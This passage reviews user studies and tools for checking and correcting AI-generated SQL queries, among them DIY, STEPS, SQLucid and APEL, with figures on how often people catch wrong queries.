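*DIY* ("Debug-It-Yourself"; Narechania, Fourney and colleagues, 2021) introduced a tool that links words in the user's question to the parts of the query they led to. If the parser has linked a word to the wrong column, table, operator or calculation, the user can pick another from a menu. The tool also explains the query in steps and runs it on a small sample of the database, so users can work out the answer themselves and compare it with the query's result.

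The sample helps users check totals and other aggregates, where NaLIR's users most often accepted wrong answers. Users can easily count seven rows by hand, which would be impractical with 4,812 employees.

The errors users can discover depend on which rows are in the sample. The manager can see that three departments went in and two came out only if one of the sampled departments has no employees. Otherwise, her own count will seem to confirm the faulty query. ParSEval, which Chen and colleagues built to test parsers, uses counterexamples, which are data on which two queries give different results. But it compares the parser's query with a correct one, which DIY's users don't have.

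A sample can also confuse people. *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies in which users were puzzled when the answer from the sample didn't match the one from the full database.

The menus cover less than the explanations. They let a user replace a column that the parser linked to a word, but not add a missing join or grouping. No word in the manager's question corresponds to `LEFT`, so there would be no menu for it.

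Narechania and colleagues watched twelve people use DIY in an exploratory study. They liked the explanations and wanted more help with complex operations such as joins. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* notes that the study gives no completion rates or times. The study therefore can't show how often people caught a wrong query.

### STEPS: rewriting one step

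That 2023 paper presents STEPS, which a team from Purdue University and two other universities built. In STEPS, users correct a query by editing its step-by-step explanation. If a step reads "Keep the records where year is 2022" and the user meant 2023, they change the number in the sentence.

STEPS then compares the old and new sentences phrase by phrase. If the user has only swapped one table, column or value for another, added a column to the "Return" step, or removed a column, a simple rule makes the same change in the SQL. For anything more complicated, a neural network translates the edited sentence into a new clause, and the rest of the query stays as it was. The Purdue team trained this network on 83,000 pairs of clauses and descriptions generated automatically from Spider's queries, and it got about 91% of clauses exactly right in testing. The user's edit shows which part of the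 query to change, which NL-EDIT had to infer from the user's comment.

STEPS sometimes has to change another clause so that the clauses work together. If the new clause mentions a table that the query doesn't use yet, STEPS adds a join to that table. The join can also drop rows, so a user who corrects one step should check the first step again.

If the manager noticed that Archive was missing, she might edit step 1 to read "include departments without employees". STEPS would probably not make that change correctly, because its simplified SQL grammar contains only the plain `JOIN` and its network was trained on Spider, whose reference queries have no outer joins.

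In a test with simulated users, STEPS raised the share of EditSQL's queries that matched the reference from 57.6% to 97.9%. MISP reached 64.4%, DIY 64.7% and NL-EDIT 66.6%. The comparison strongly favours STEPS because its simulated user found every error and corrected it with a machine paraphrase of the explanation STEPS would give for the right clause. The same paraphrasing software had produced part of the training data. NL-EDIT's figure, by contrast, comes from corrections that people wrote. The Purdue team calls the simulation optimistic and regards it as an upper limit.

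### SQLucid: looking up the data behind a sentence

Before designing SQLucid, Tian and colleagues asked three people to try STEPS. The participants spent a lot of time switching between tables to find the columns mentioned in the explanations, and they struggled to understand joins. SQLucid keeps the parser, explanations and correction method of STEPS, and adds two ways to look at the data.

When a user hovers over a column name in the explanation, SQLucid opens the right table and highlights the column. Clicking a step's number runs the query up to that step and shows the result. SQLucid builds this partial query by combining the step with all the earlier ones and adding whatever the database needs to run it, such as `SELECT *`, which returns every column. It runs partial queries on the whole database, which avoids the mismatches that confused DIY's users, but users no longer have a small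 sample they can check by hand.

Tian and colleagues illustrate this with an invented user, Alice, who asks which airport had the most flights to the top destination in the first quarter of 2022. SQLucid explains the query in two parts, one that finds the most popular destination and one that finds the airport. In the first part, Alice notices the step "Keep the records where month is January". She changes it to cover January to March and adds a step for the year 2022. To check the join, she looks up a few rows of the merged table in the original tables and finds that they match.

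Alice ends up "convinced that the result is correct", but her edits affect only the part of the query that finds the destination. The part that finds the airport still counts flights to that destination in all the months and years in the database. If she wanted the airport with the most flights in that quarter, which is at least as natural a reading of her question, the query is still wrong. The remaining sentences in the explanation all describe the query accurately, and the error is a missing step. Her check of the join has a similar gap, because she confirmed that the rows in the merged table were right, which doesn't show whether the join had dropped any.

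### What the user studies found

Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with MISP and DIY in a study with thirty students. Each participant used all three tools in random order. With each tool, they had ten minutes for eight tasks from Spider, two from each of its four difficulty levels. For each task, they read a description, typed a question, and then checked and corrected the query. A task counted as finished when the participant was satisfied with the query.

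| | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks right, of 8: people who had never used SQL (15) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Tasks right, of 8: people who knew the basics (10) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Tasks right, of 8: people fluent in SQL (5) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Tasks finished, of 8: everyone | 3.0 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Share of finished tasks that were right | 56% | 67% | 85% |
| Average confidence, of 7 | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.42 |

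People who had never used SQL did almost as well with SQLucid as those who wrote it fluently. Only five participants were fluent, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The table shows how many tasks people completed correctly within a time limit, so its figures reflect both speed and accuracy. Tian and colleagues don't report the share of wrong answers at each level of expertise, which would show whether knowing SQL helped people notice errors.

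SQLucid's biggest advantage was on the hardest tasks. Participants solved an average of 1.14 of the two "extra hard" tasks with SQLucid, 0.35 with DIY and 0.12 with MISP.

The parser's first query was right about half the time with each tool (48% with SQLucid and DIY, 51% with MISP). With SQLucid, roughly 52% of the queries started out wrong and 15% of the finished ones were still wrong, so participants fixed about seven in ten of the wrong queries. The same calculation gives a bit more than one in three for DIY and one in ten for MISP. These estimates are rough because people skipped some tasks and ran out of time for others. People have to notice an error before they can fix it, so participants using SQLucid probably caught at least 70% of the wrong queries on finished tasks. That is well above the 45% caught in Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's confirmation test, where people saw only one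 sentence per program.

The study of STEPS had the same design and 24 participants, ten of whom had never used SQL. With STEPS, they finished 6.7 tasks on average and got 86% of them right, compared with 57% with MISP and 68% with DIY. Again, participants at all levels of expertise did about equally well with each tool. However, the two studies may have shared some sessions, so their results may not be independent. Both papers report the same numbers of finished tasks for MISP and DIY, the same average session length of 79 minutes, and a nearly identical remark by participant P12.

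In both studies, the winning tool's designers ran the test and built the versions of the rival tools used in it. They had to recreate DIY because its code was not public. They gave all three tools a similar look, and in the SQLucid study also the same parser. But the training video for STEPS, which had more features to explain, lasted six minutes, compared with three for MISP and two for DIY. All thirty participants in the SQLucid study said they would choose SQLucid for their own work, though some may have said so out of politeness because its designers ran the study.

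The tasks were also easier to check than most real questions in one respect, because participants could compare the steps with a written description. A manager who wants to know how many people work in each department has no such description, and may not have thought about empty departments until she sees one. However, the participants did not know the data. Even SQLucid's lead author got only 89 of 100 Spider tasks right with it. Some failures came from mismatches such as looking for citizenship "French" in a table that recorded it as "France".

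### Confidence grew faster than accuracy

In the main SQLucid study, confidence and accuracy were both lowest with MISP, higher with DIY and highest with SQLucid. But participants rated their confidence once per tool, not once per query, so the ratings can't show whether they felt less sure about wrong queries. With SQLucid, average confidence was 6.42 out of 7, although about one in seven finished tasks was wrong.

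In a smaller study of what the added features contributed, eight people used four versions of SQLucid: one with only the written steps, one that added highlighting, one that added the intermediate tables, and one that added both.

| Version | Tasks finished, of 8 | Right among finished |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate tables | 5.9 | 83.5% |
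| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The features mainly saved time. With both features, the eight participants together finished about twelve more tasks than with the written steps alone, but the share of right answers rose by less than three percentage points. They accepted about the same number of wrong answers in both cases, seven or eight in total. Their confidence rose significantly. One participant said that the intermediate results "give me confidence about the final outcome".

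Some of that confidence may have been justified, because people who have looked at the tables have more evidence than people who have only read a sentence, even if they reach the same verdict. But if a tool makes users more certain without making them much better at finding errors, they may rely on its answers more than they should. Eight people are too few to settle this. The tasks also could not show whether intermediate tables help users notice missing rows like Archive's, because the inner join is always correct in Spider.

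### Diagrams for people who know some SQL

Some queries are awkward to explain in steps. For example, to find drinkers who like a unique set of beers, a SQL query has to select drinkers for whom there is no other drinker such that there is no beer that only one of the two likes. A reader given this as a list of sentences would still have to work out how the negatives fit together.

Leventidis, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2020) instead draw the query as a diagram in *QueryVis*. Boxes stand for tables, and lines connect the columns that the query compares. A dashed frame around a box means that no matching row exists, and a double frame means that the condition holds for every matching row. They proved that each diagram has only one logical reading if the query follows some common patterns and has at most three levels of nesting.

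The experiment involved 42 Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a short SQL test. After a two- to three-minute tutorial, each worker interpreted nine queries, some shown as SQL, some as diagrams and some as both. For each query, they chose among four very similar descriptions, such as artists with no album containing a certain kind of track and artists with at least one album containing no such track. Users have a similar task when they confirm an interpretation.

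The workers were about 20% faster with the diagrams than with SQL text. They also made 21% fewer errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). When they saw the diagram and the SQL together, they were no faster than with SQL alone. Leventidis and colleagues had planned for 84 participants but ended up with only half that number, after excluding another 38 workers for rushing or cheating. They also left three queries with `GROUP BY` out of the published results because that part of the notation was still under development. The department query would have been left out for the same reason.

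*SQLVis* (Miedema and Fletcher, 2021) is aimed at people who are learning to write SQL. It draws a graph of the tables, the selected columns and the keys that connect them. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared SQLVis, DIY and MISP with editing the SQL by hand and found that none of them brought an overall gain. Neither QueryVis nor SQLVis was designed for people who know no SQL, and SQLucid does not use diagrams because they can be too complicated for such users.

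### Steps in the age of language models

Language models have made it easier to write both the query and its steps. They word the steps in two systems described earlier, a 2025 data-annotation tool that builds on STEPS and the models that Qiu and colleagues trained for medical records in 2026. A current model could also turn "include departments without employees" into an outer join, a correction that STEPS probably couldn't make.

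Checking every step makes less sense when the parser is usually right. SQLucid's participants took about a minute and a half per task, during which they looked up data from the explanation about ten times and opened three or four intermediate tables. This was worthwhile because half of the first queries were wrong. If the parser were right nineteen times in twenty, finding each wrong query would take about half an hour at the same pace, though somewhat less because correct queries need no fixing. Few people would keep that up, but language models still make silent errors, which Alrashed and colleagues call "deceptive failures".

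To reduce the work, seven of SQLucid's participants suggested showing a confidence score beside each step, so that they would know where to look, and two others asked for several answers to choose from. Confidence scores would have the same weakness as MISP's threshold, since a parser can be very confident about an inner join even when it is wrong.

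## Two controlled experiments on checking and repairing generated queries

A tool that explains queries has to work better than simply showing people the SQL and letting them edit it. Ning, Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2023, in *An Empirical Study of Model Errors and User Error Discovery*, and Ning and colleagues published an extended version in 2024. Ipeirotis and Zheng later asked whether people who know SQL get better answers by checking a language model's queries or by writing their own.

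### Four ways to repair a wrong query

The 26 participants in Ning's experiment came from an American university campus. Nine were novices who had never used SQL or did not know its syntax, ten knew the basics, and seven were experienced. Every query they saw was a real mistake that one of three parsers had made on Spider. These parsers got between 54% and 81% of the test questions right. (The 2024 version also analyses the errors of a parser that uses GPT-4, but the participants did not see those.)

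For each query, the software picked one of four conditions at random: editing the SQL by hand with no other help, DIY's steps and menus, SQLVis's diagrams, or MISP's dialogue. Participants could also edit the SQL by hand in the three tool conditions. They worked for 45 minutes and got through an average of 22 queries.

| | By hand | DIY | SQLVis | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries repaired: all | 55% | 56% | 60% | 53% |
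| Queries repaired: easy | 64% | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Queries repaired: medium | 64% | 64% | 71% | 50% |
| Queries repaired: hard | 21% | 36% | 36% | 29% |
| Seconds per successful repair | 110 | 111 | 116 | 129 |
| Participants who found it most useful, of 26 | 7 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| Participants who found it least useful, of 26 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| How often novices used the tool | – | 86% | 88% | 38% |
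| How often intermediate users used it | – | 84% | 90% | 44% |
| How often experienced users used it | – | 53% | 43% | 41% |

The differences in the first row could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.82), and so could the differences in time (*p* = 0.52). The condition clearly affected speed only on easy queries, where editing by hand took 32 seconds on average and the dialogue took 96.

With about 140 queries per condition, though, the experiment could easily have missed a useful overall improvement, such as ten percentage points. All twelve percentages by difficulty are multiples of one fourteenth, so each is probably based on only fourteen queries. In that case, the gap on hard queries between 21% by hand and 36% with DIY is a difference of two queries.

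The tools may also have helped more than the table shows, because Ning and colleagues counted a task as editing by hand whenever the participant ignored the tool on offer. Participants ignored the dialogue in about six tasks out of ten. The experienced ones also ignored the steps and diagrams about half the time because, as one put it, "most errors can be found at first glance". Many easy repairs by skilled people therefore ended up in the "by hand" column. If everyone did the same number of tasks in each condition, the seven experienced participants did about a third of the tasks in that column, but less than a fifth of those under DIY and SQLVis.

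Ning and colleagues do not report repair rates by expertise, so the study does not show how well the nine novices did. The results suggest that faulty joins are harder to repair than wrong values in filters, where the mistake is in one place. Participants fixed 48% of faulty joins, which also took them longest, and 61% of wrong filter values. This comparison is uncertain because another table in the paper gives the repair rate for wrong values as 33%.

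### Why the tools had looked better before

Half of the participants ranked DIY first, and nobody ranked it last. Most found its steps useful for finding mistakes, but half thought it was no use for repairing them, because its menus could not add a missing clause.

The dialogue was unpopular at every level of expertise. It sometimes introduced new errors, as when one participant asked it to change a column in `SELECT` and it changed the column in `JOIN` as well. It also gave no explanation to help people check the new query. DIY had a similar gap, and one participant commented, "I did not trust my own edits".

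Ning and colleagues think the tools did worse than in their original evaluations mainly because the errors were harder. Earlier studies had used simpler datasets, or parsers that failed on simple questions. This is plausible for MISP, whose designers tested it mostly on single tables. But the earlier evidence was also weak, since MISP had helped real users much less than simulated ones and the study of *DIY* was only exploratory.

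Participants in the SQLucid study by Tian and colleagues, which also used Spider, repaired far fewer of the wrong queries with MISP and DIY than Ning's participants did. Ning's participants probably did better because 17 of the 26 knew some SQL and could rewrite the query when the tool didn't work. Ning and colleagues also left out Spider's "extra hard" questions, which Tian and colleagues included. The five people who wrote the 2024 version of Ning's study also worked on STEPS, a rival to the tools they tested.

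Because every query was wrong and participants had watched a tutorial on fixing errors, the experiment measured how well people repaired queries but not how often they would notice that a query was wrong. If someone clicked "Next" without changing the query, Ning and colleagues treated the task as skipped and removed it. This happened in fewer than one task in ten, but it removed the only possible evidence of missed errors, since a person who mistook a wrong query for a right one would also have clicked "Next" without changing it.

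### Checking a query instead of writing one

Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited twenty analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten, chosen at random, used a commercial assistant running on GPT-4o that turned their questions into SQL, which they could read and edit before running. The other ten wrote SQL by hand. Everyone attempted the same twelve BIRD questions, with hints that named the columns and operations to use, so little ambiguity remained.

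People with the assistant were 31% faster, taking about seven minutes per question instead of ten and a half. But they got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for those who wrote SQL by hand.

| Final answers | With the assistant | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, with a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
| Wrong, with an error message | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong, with an empty result | 5 | 2 |
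| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, type of failure unclear | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 120 |

With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The true difference could be anything from 39 points in favour of writing by hand to 2 points in favour of the assistant. All eleven missing answers in the assistant group came from one person, for whom the system kept timing out. Without that person, the assistant group got 50% right and the gap shrinks to 14 points. People with the assistant were also faster, so they produced about as many right answers per hour (4.6, against 4.2 by hand).

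Excluding missing answers, a little over 60% of the wrong answers in both groups came from queries that ran and returned something plausible, so silent errors were not unique to the machine.

One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the assistant submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams. It returned 39 instead of 21, an error that can't be seen from the number alone. Someone who reads SQL could have noticed the pattern `'%Adam%'`, in which each percent sign stands for any text, but anyone else would have needed to see the matching names, where the Adamses are easy to spot.

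### Satisfied users with wrong answers

Eleven participants left usable think-aloud recordings. One person using the assistant said, "Okay yes, the query given by the AI is correct", before announcing a quick check. Participants in the assistant group voiced satisfaction during 23 tasks and got 13 of them (57%) right, compared with 38% of the tasks where they voiced none. That difference could easily be chance. Among people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%.

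Confusion was a better signal of whether participants had solved a task. Participants using the assistant solved 31% of the tasks in which they sounded confused and 67% of the others, but only four of the eleven recordings came from people using it. Ipeirotis and Zheng also counted any positive remark, including one about an intermediate step, so positive remarks do not always show what people thought of the final answer.

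People who had the assistant looked up tables and columns on nearly every task but still submitted many wrong queries. The data cannot show whether this checking helped, because the system did not record the assistant's original SQL. A wrong submission could be a machine error that the user missed or a correct query that the user broke. Ipeirotis and Zheng therefore leave open whether users catch a wrong query that produces no error, and call this the most important question for further work.

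(The first version of their paper, from 2025, gave accuracy figures that pointed the other way. Ipeirotis and Zheng could not trace those figures to graded answers, so they graded every submission again from the raw data. They also withdrew a comparison of users' trust, because they found no data from the questionnaire it was supposed to rest on.)

### Debugging with a 2026 language model

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied sixteen people using newer models than GPT-4o. Half of them had less than a year's experience with SQL. The researchers wrote four faulty queries that even database experts would find hard to debug. Participants could use ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for three of the queries and only a search engine for the fourth, with up to twenty minutes per query.

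| | With ChatGPT | Search engine only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 | 5 |
| Finished and right | 23 | 1 |

Sullivan and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory, since each person had only one task without ChatGPT. They also gave the faulty queries to the models alone, and GPT-5.4 repaired 90% to 100% of them. People with access to the model got 23 of 43 right (53%).

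Some of the gap arose because participants ran out of time in eight of the 43 tasks and gave up on three more. But many also chose not to hand the problem over to ChatGPT. They asked it to find or fix the error in only about a quarter of their prompts. In the rest, they asked for explanations or for help with a small step. Of the 60 prompts that involved SQL, 33 included no information about the database or what the query was supposed to do, so ChatGPT had to guess what would count as a mistake. Some participants left this information out deliberately because they wanted to learn or to stay responsible for the solution.

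In the other nine failures, participants thought they had finished the task. They typically spent five and a half minutes working out what the question and query meant, and just over a minute verifying the repaired query. In three tasks, they finished without verifying anything. They reported high trust in ChatGPT's answers, but correctly answered only 14 of 24 questions about the queries they had just worked on with its help.

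A person who cannot read SQL would probably do better to give a current model the question, the query and the whole problem. Someone must still suspect that the query is wrong, though, and Sullivan's participants knew from the start that their queries were wrong.

One participant built a tiny dataset to see the error occur, and another asked ChatGPT for test cases that would expose an error. *Understanding Queries by Conditional Instances* (2022) reports a study of this kind of help, in which 64 students used small example databases to look for errors in two SQL queries, each with two major mistakes. In preliminary tests, people did much better with the examples than without them. The researchers then dropped the condition without examples, partly because it made the survey so long that people were reluctant to take part, so the final study did not measure the size of the benefit.

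### Seeded errors and people who know no SQL

An experimenter can measure a catch rate by showing people a mix of right and wrong queries, without saying which are which, and counting how many of each they reject. Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting, or "seeding", errors in this way.

*Semantic Decomposition of Question and SQL for Text-to-SQL Parsing* (2023) asked four software engineers, each with more than five years' experience, to judge whether a sample of 22 complex queries were correct. Half of the queries were wrong, so guessing would get about half the answers right. The engineers judged 34% of cases correctly when they saw SQL and 67% when they saw QPL, a notation that breaks a query into smaller steps. Four people are too few for firm figures, but the task was evidently hard even for experienced programmers.

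For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Building Interactive Text-to-SQL Systems*, Koops (2022) tested people who said they did not know SQL. Participants saw a question about a dog kennel, the kennel's tables, and an answer, then typed "yes" or "no" to say whether the answer was right and gave a reason. Koops prepared a right and a wrong answer to each of eight questions, basing the wrong answers on errors made by the parser RAT-SQL. No table had more than fifteen rows, so people could check everything by hand. The analysis covers 284 participants.

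Half of them also saw words in the question coloured to match the columns the parser had linked them to, an idea from DIY. The colours made no overall difference to accuracy or speed. *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024) tested three levels of explanation on 97 people with no background in computer science or SQL, and warns that rich explanations may confuse such users and reduce their trust.

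Koops's participants were right 70% of the time when judged only on their "yes" or "no" answers, but 35% of the time when Koops also required a valid reason. The table shows the eight wrong answers.

| Question | What was wrong with the answer | Rejected for the right reason | Rejected for another reason | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of all dogs | Added an irrelevant id number | 10% | 45% | 44% |
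| Cost of the most expensive charge | Gave the name of the charge | 42% | 53% | 5% |
| Names of owners and their dogs | Left out the dogs | 85% | 7% | 8% |
| Email, cell and home phone of each professional | Left out the cell phone | 60% | 4% | 36% |
| Number of dogs below the average age | Counted all 15 dogs instead of 9 | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| States where both owners and professionals live | Listed id numbers | 58% | 30% | 12% |
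| Number of dogs without any treatment | Counted all 15 dogs instead of 6 | 36% | 42% | 21% |
| Number of professionals who gave no treatment | Counted all 15 professionals instead of 7 | 46% | 42% | 12% |

(The fourth column includes a few people who said "yes" but described the error correctly.)

Averaging these figures gives a catch rate of about 80%, but participants identified the actual error in only about half the cases. They also rejected about 31% of the correct answers. Both rates are rough, because Koops reports them question by question, and many people would not call an extra id number an error. Half the answers were wrong, which probably made participants more suspicious than ordinary users would be. Many also found the software difficult, which may have led them to misjudge some answers.

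Their reasons show both too much trust and misplaced doubt. One person accepted an average because "I would assume the computer knows how to calculate averages", and another because the number looked "very precise". Others objected to the data instead of the answer, for example because a phone number looked odd.

The three counting questions come closest to silent errors, because 15 looks as plausible as 9, 6 or 7 until one checks the tables. Participants rejected about 83% of the wrong counts but also about 51% of the right ones, so a rejection was weak evidence of a mistake, even though the tables were small enough to count by hand.

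Across all eight questions, the formula from the opening section gives a factor of about 3.5, twice that of Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme's confirmation test. This would raise a parser's accuracy from 85% to about 95% among accepted answers, but people would also reject almost a third of the right answers. If the parser were right 95% of the time, about seven in eight rejections would be mistaken.

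## APEL: judging a query by what it returns on a tiny database

Small tables let people check an answer by hand, as in DIY and Koops's experiment, but they reveal a mistake only if they happen to contain the right rows. *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) introduced APEL, which creates those rows on purpose. A language model proposes several queries, and APEL builds a tiny database on which they return different results. A person who doesn't know SQL then picks the result that answers the question, without reading the queries or descriptions of them.

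Zhong and colleagues designed APEL for annotation, which means pairing questions with correct queries for training and testing parsers. Its users therefore judge questions someone else wrote.

### Two students called Alice

One request in the APEL paper is to find the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. One candidate query lists the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. Another finds the students who own both animals and returns their first names. Even experts find it hard to choose between them by reading the SQL, and "the first names of students who have a cat and a dog" fairly describes both.

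To separate them, the database needs two students who share a first name. Zhong and colleagues use Alice Jones, who owns a dog, and Alice Smith, who owns a cat. With a third student who owns both, the whole database could look like this:

| Student | Pet |
|---|---|
| Alice Jones | dog |
| Alice Smith | cat |
| Ben Cole | dog |
| Ben Cole | cat |

The first query returns Alice and Ben, and the second returns only Ben. Most people can see that neither Alice has both pets, so they choose "Ben", which counts against the first query.

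### How one answer changes the probabilities

APEL starts with a probability for each candidate query. Zhong and colleagues sampled about 4,000 queries per question from Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. They merged queries that returned the same results on 1,000 random databases, kept the 16 most frequent groups, and used each group's frequency as its probability.

Because people make mistakes, APEL does not discard a candidate after one unfavourable answer. It uses Bayes' rule to lower the candidate's probability. If *i*ₜ is the database in round *t*, *s*(*i*ₜ) is what candidate *s* returns on it, and *r*ₜ is the result the person picks, then

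*p*ₜ(*s*) ∝ *p*ₜ₋₁(*s*) × *p*(*r*ₜ | *s*(*i*ₜ)).

The last factor is the chance that the person would pick *r*ₜ if *s* were the right query.

APEL chooses the database by its expected information gain, the amount by which the person's answer should reduce the uncertainty about which candidate is right. It measures uncertainty as entropy:

H(*p*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, and a single certain candidate has an entropy of 0. The expected gain is the entropy before the question minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the probability of each answer.

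Suppose that, for the question about employees in each department, the parser gives 50% probability to the inner join, 30% to the outer join that counts employees, and 20% to the outer join with `COUNT(*)`, which counts one employee in Archive when there are none. These invented probabilities have an entropy of 1.49 bits. On the firm's three departments, each candidate returns a different result. Suppose also that the person picks the right result 70% of the time and each wrong one 15% of the time.

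If the person picks the result in which Archive has 0 employees, the calculation is:

- inner join: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075
- outer join: 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.210
- outer join with `COUNT(*)`: 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030

These numbers add up to 0.315, the chance of getting this answer. Dividing each by 0.315 gives the new probabilities in the second row of the table.

| Result the person picks | Chance | Inner join | Outer join | `COUNT(*)` | Entropy left |
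|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Archive | 42.5% | 82.4% | 10.6% | 7.1% | 0.84 |
| Archive 0 | 31.5% | 23.8% | 66.7% | 9.5% | 1.21 |
| Archive 1 | 26.0% | 28.8% | 17.3% | 53.8% | 1.44 |

The average remaining entropy is 0.425 × 0.84 + 0.315 × 1.21 + 0.26 × 1.44, or about 1.11 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.37 bits. A person who never made mistakes would provide all 1.49 bits, so an error rate of 30% removes three quarters of the information in the answer. If every department had an employee, all three candidates would return the same table, and the expected gain would be zero however careful the person was.

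The manager's answer has raised the probability of the outer join from 30% to 67%. A second answer in its favour, on another database that separates all three candidates, would bring it to 90.3%. APEL stops asking once a candidate passes 90%.

### Fuzz, then drop

APEL's databases must be small enough for a person to work out the right result, but candidate queries often return the same result on a very small database. APEL therefore starts with large databases, which usually contain a row that makes the candidates return different results, and shrinks them. Zhong and colleagues call this procedure "fuzz-then-drop".

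APEL creates its databases by fuzzing, a software-testing technique that generates large amounts of random input to expose faults. It generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected information gain. It then removes a random 5% of the rows. If the gain falls, it tries up to 20 different removals and keeps the best. It repeats this many times and chooses the most informative database with no more than 30 rows, or 15 if possible. After three complete runs, it takes the best result and removes any tables and columns that no candidate query uses.

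Zhong and colleagues tested the procedure on about half of Spider's development questions, with a simulated user who always picked the result of Spider's reference query. Codex's first choice was right for 72% of the questions. Asking the user one question per query about Spider's own databases, which averaged 33,295 rows, raised this to 86%. One question about APEL's tiny databases raised it only to 81%, so they reveal less per question than the large ones. Up to three questions raised it to 91%, with databases that had only about ten rows in total per query.

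Random rows can also confuse people. Early versions put the United States in Asia, or asked for the youngest person in a section with only one member. APEL now copies values from a real database and sometimes changes a number by one. To avoid pointless questions, it adds simplified queries to the candidates, such as one that leaves out the step of finding the minimum. The search then favours databases on which that step changes the result.

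APEL also tries to keep a column's values unique if they are unique in the real database. This makes the rows look more natural, but it could rule out the two Alices. APEL relaxes such constraints only when it cannot otherwise find a database that separates any of the candidates. If the candidates also differ in a more obvious way, it may never test the subtle difference.

The search took up to several minutes per database. For their study, Zhong and colleagues prepared databases in advance for every sequence of answers a person might give, which took about 100 hours of processor time for 240 questions. A manager waiting for an answer could not have used APEL in this form.

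### Eleven students and 240 questions

Zhong and colleagues recruited eleven university students who were not studying computer science and had never used SQL. The students watched a 12-minute video about reading linked tables, then worked through questions from Spider. The databases had eight rows on average, and for each one the students saw up to six possible results and the option "none of the above". When they pointed at a value, the screen highlighted the same value everywhere else, which helped them follow links between tables.

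On average, 2.5 students worked on each of the 240 questions, and each student judged about two databases per question. They picked the right result 72% of the time. To combine their answers, Zhong and colleagues estimated how often each student erred and how hard each subject area was. They made these estimates without the correct queries, by giving more weight to students who tended to agree with the others and with Codex.

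| Share of queries right | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| APEL with one student's answers | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| APEL with all students' answers | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Spider's expert annotators | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Ceiling: a right query was among the candidates | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

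The students raised accuracy from 59% to 75%, which was just over half of the possible improvement. They helped most on hard questions, where accuracy rose by 30 percentage points. On extra hard questions, it rose by only 11 points out of a possible 33, and combining several students' answers did no better than using one student's. On easy questions, using a single student's answers made the queries slightly worse.

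The students' tie with Spider's experts needs some qualification, because the experts wrote their queries from scratch while the students chose among results that a parser had supplied. Two of the researchers also established the correct queries by using APEL and discussing any disagreements. They kept Spider's query whenever they considered the question ambiguous. Still, this standard probably favours distinctions that show up on tiny databases, which are the ones APEL's questions cover.

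### What the experts had got wrong

Zhong and colleagues corrected 61 of Spider's 240 reference queries, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. One mistake came from misreading a table that lists each orchestra's founding year and recording company. For "Which recording company was founded the earliest?", the reference query returns the company that records the oldest orchestra. The database does not hold companies' founding dates, so the right response is that the question cannot be answered from it, but neither Spider nor APEL offered that option.

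Other reference queries worked only for some data. A query for countries with a republican government matched only the exact value "Republic" and so missed any "Federal Republic". A query for the youngest person returned one name even if two people tied for youngest. The reference query for the number of concerts for each singer used an inner join, which drops singers with no concerts, just as the manager's query drops Archive.

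Zhong and colleagues note that Spider's creators chose short, plausible queries in 2018, when parsers were weak and had to be trained on something easy. Some corrections may also reflect a preference rather than a mistake, since a person who asks for the youngest employee may want only one name.

Later audits suggest that the sample was typical. *GBV-SQL* (2025) found 245 faulty items among Spider's 1,034 development questions, or 24%, compared with 25% in the APEL study. Its count includes badly worded questions as well as wrong queries. Jin and Zhu also checked Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor, and found errors in 62.8% of the 121 questions whose reference queries are public. In one of them, the annotators had swapped latitude and longitude, so a query about the weather near a place searched the wrong location.

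### Judging what a query does

Zhong and colleagues argue that people cannot be expected to recognise a complex program from a paraphrase, although several earlier systems assumed they could. A paraphrase works only if it mentions the detail that matters and the reader can imagine its consequences. With a tiny database, the reader sees what the query returns and only has to know what the answer should be.

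A study outside SQL gives this argument some support. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language explanations of analyses that a language model had programmed. The researchers had checked that the explanations matched the code. They warned participants repeatedly that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus to those who did best at finding them. Participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that nobody noticed. They overlooked missing steps more often than wrong ones. Several wanted concrete data, and one complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

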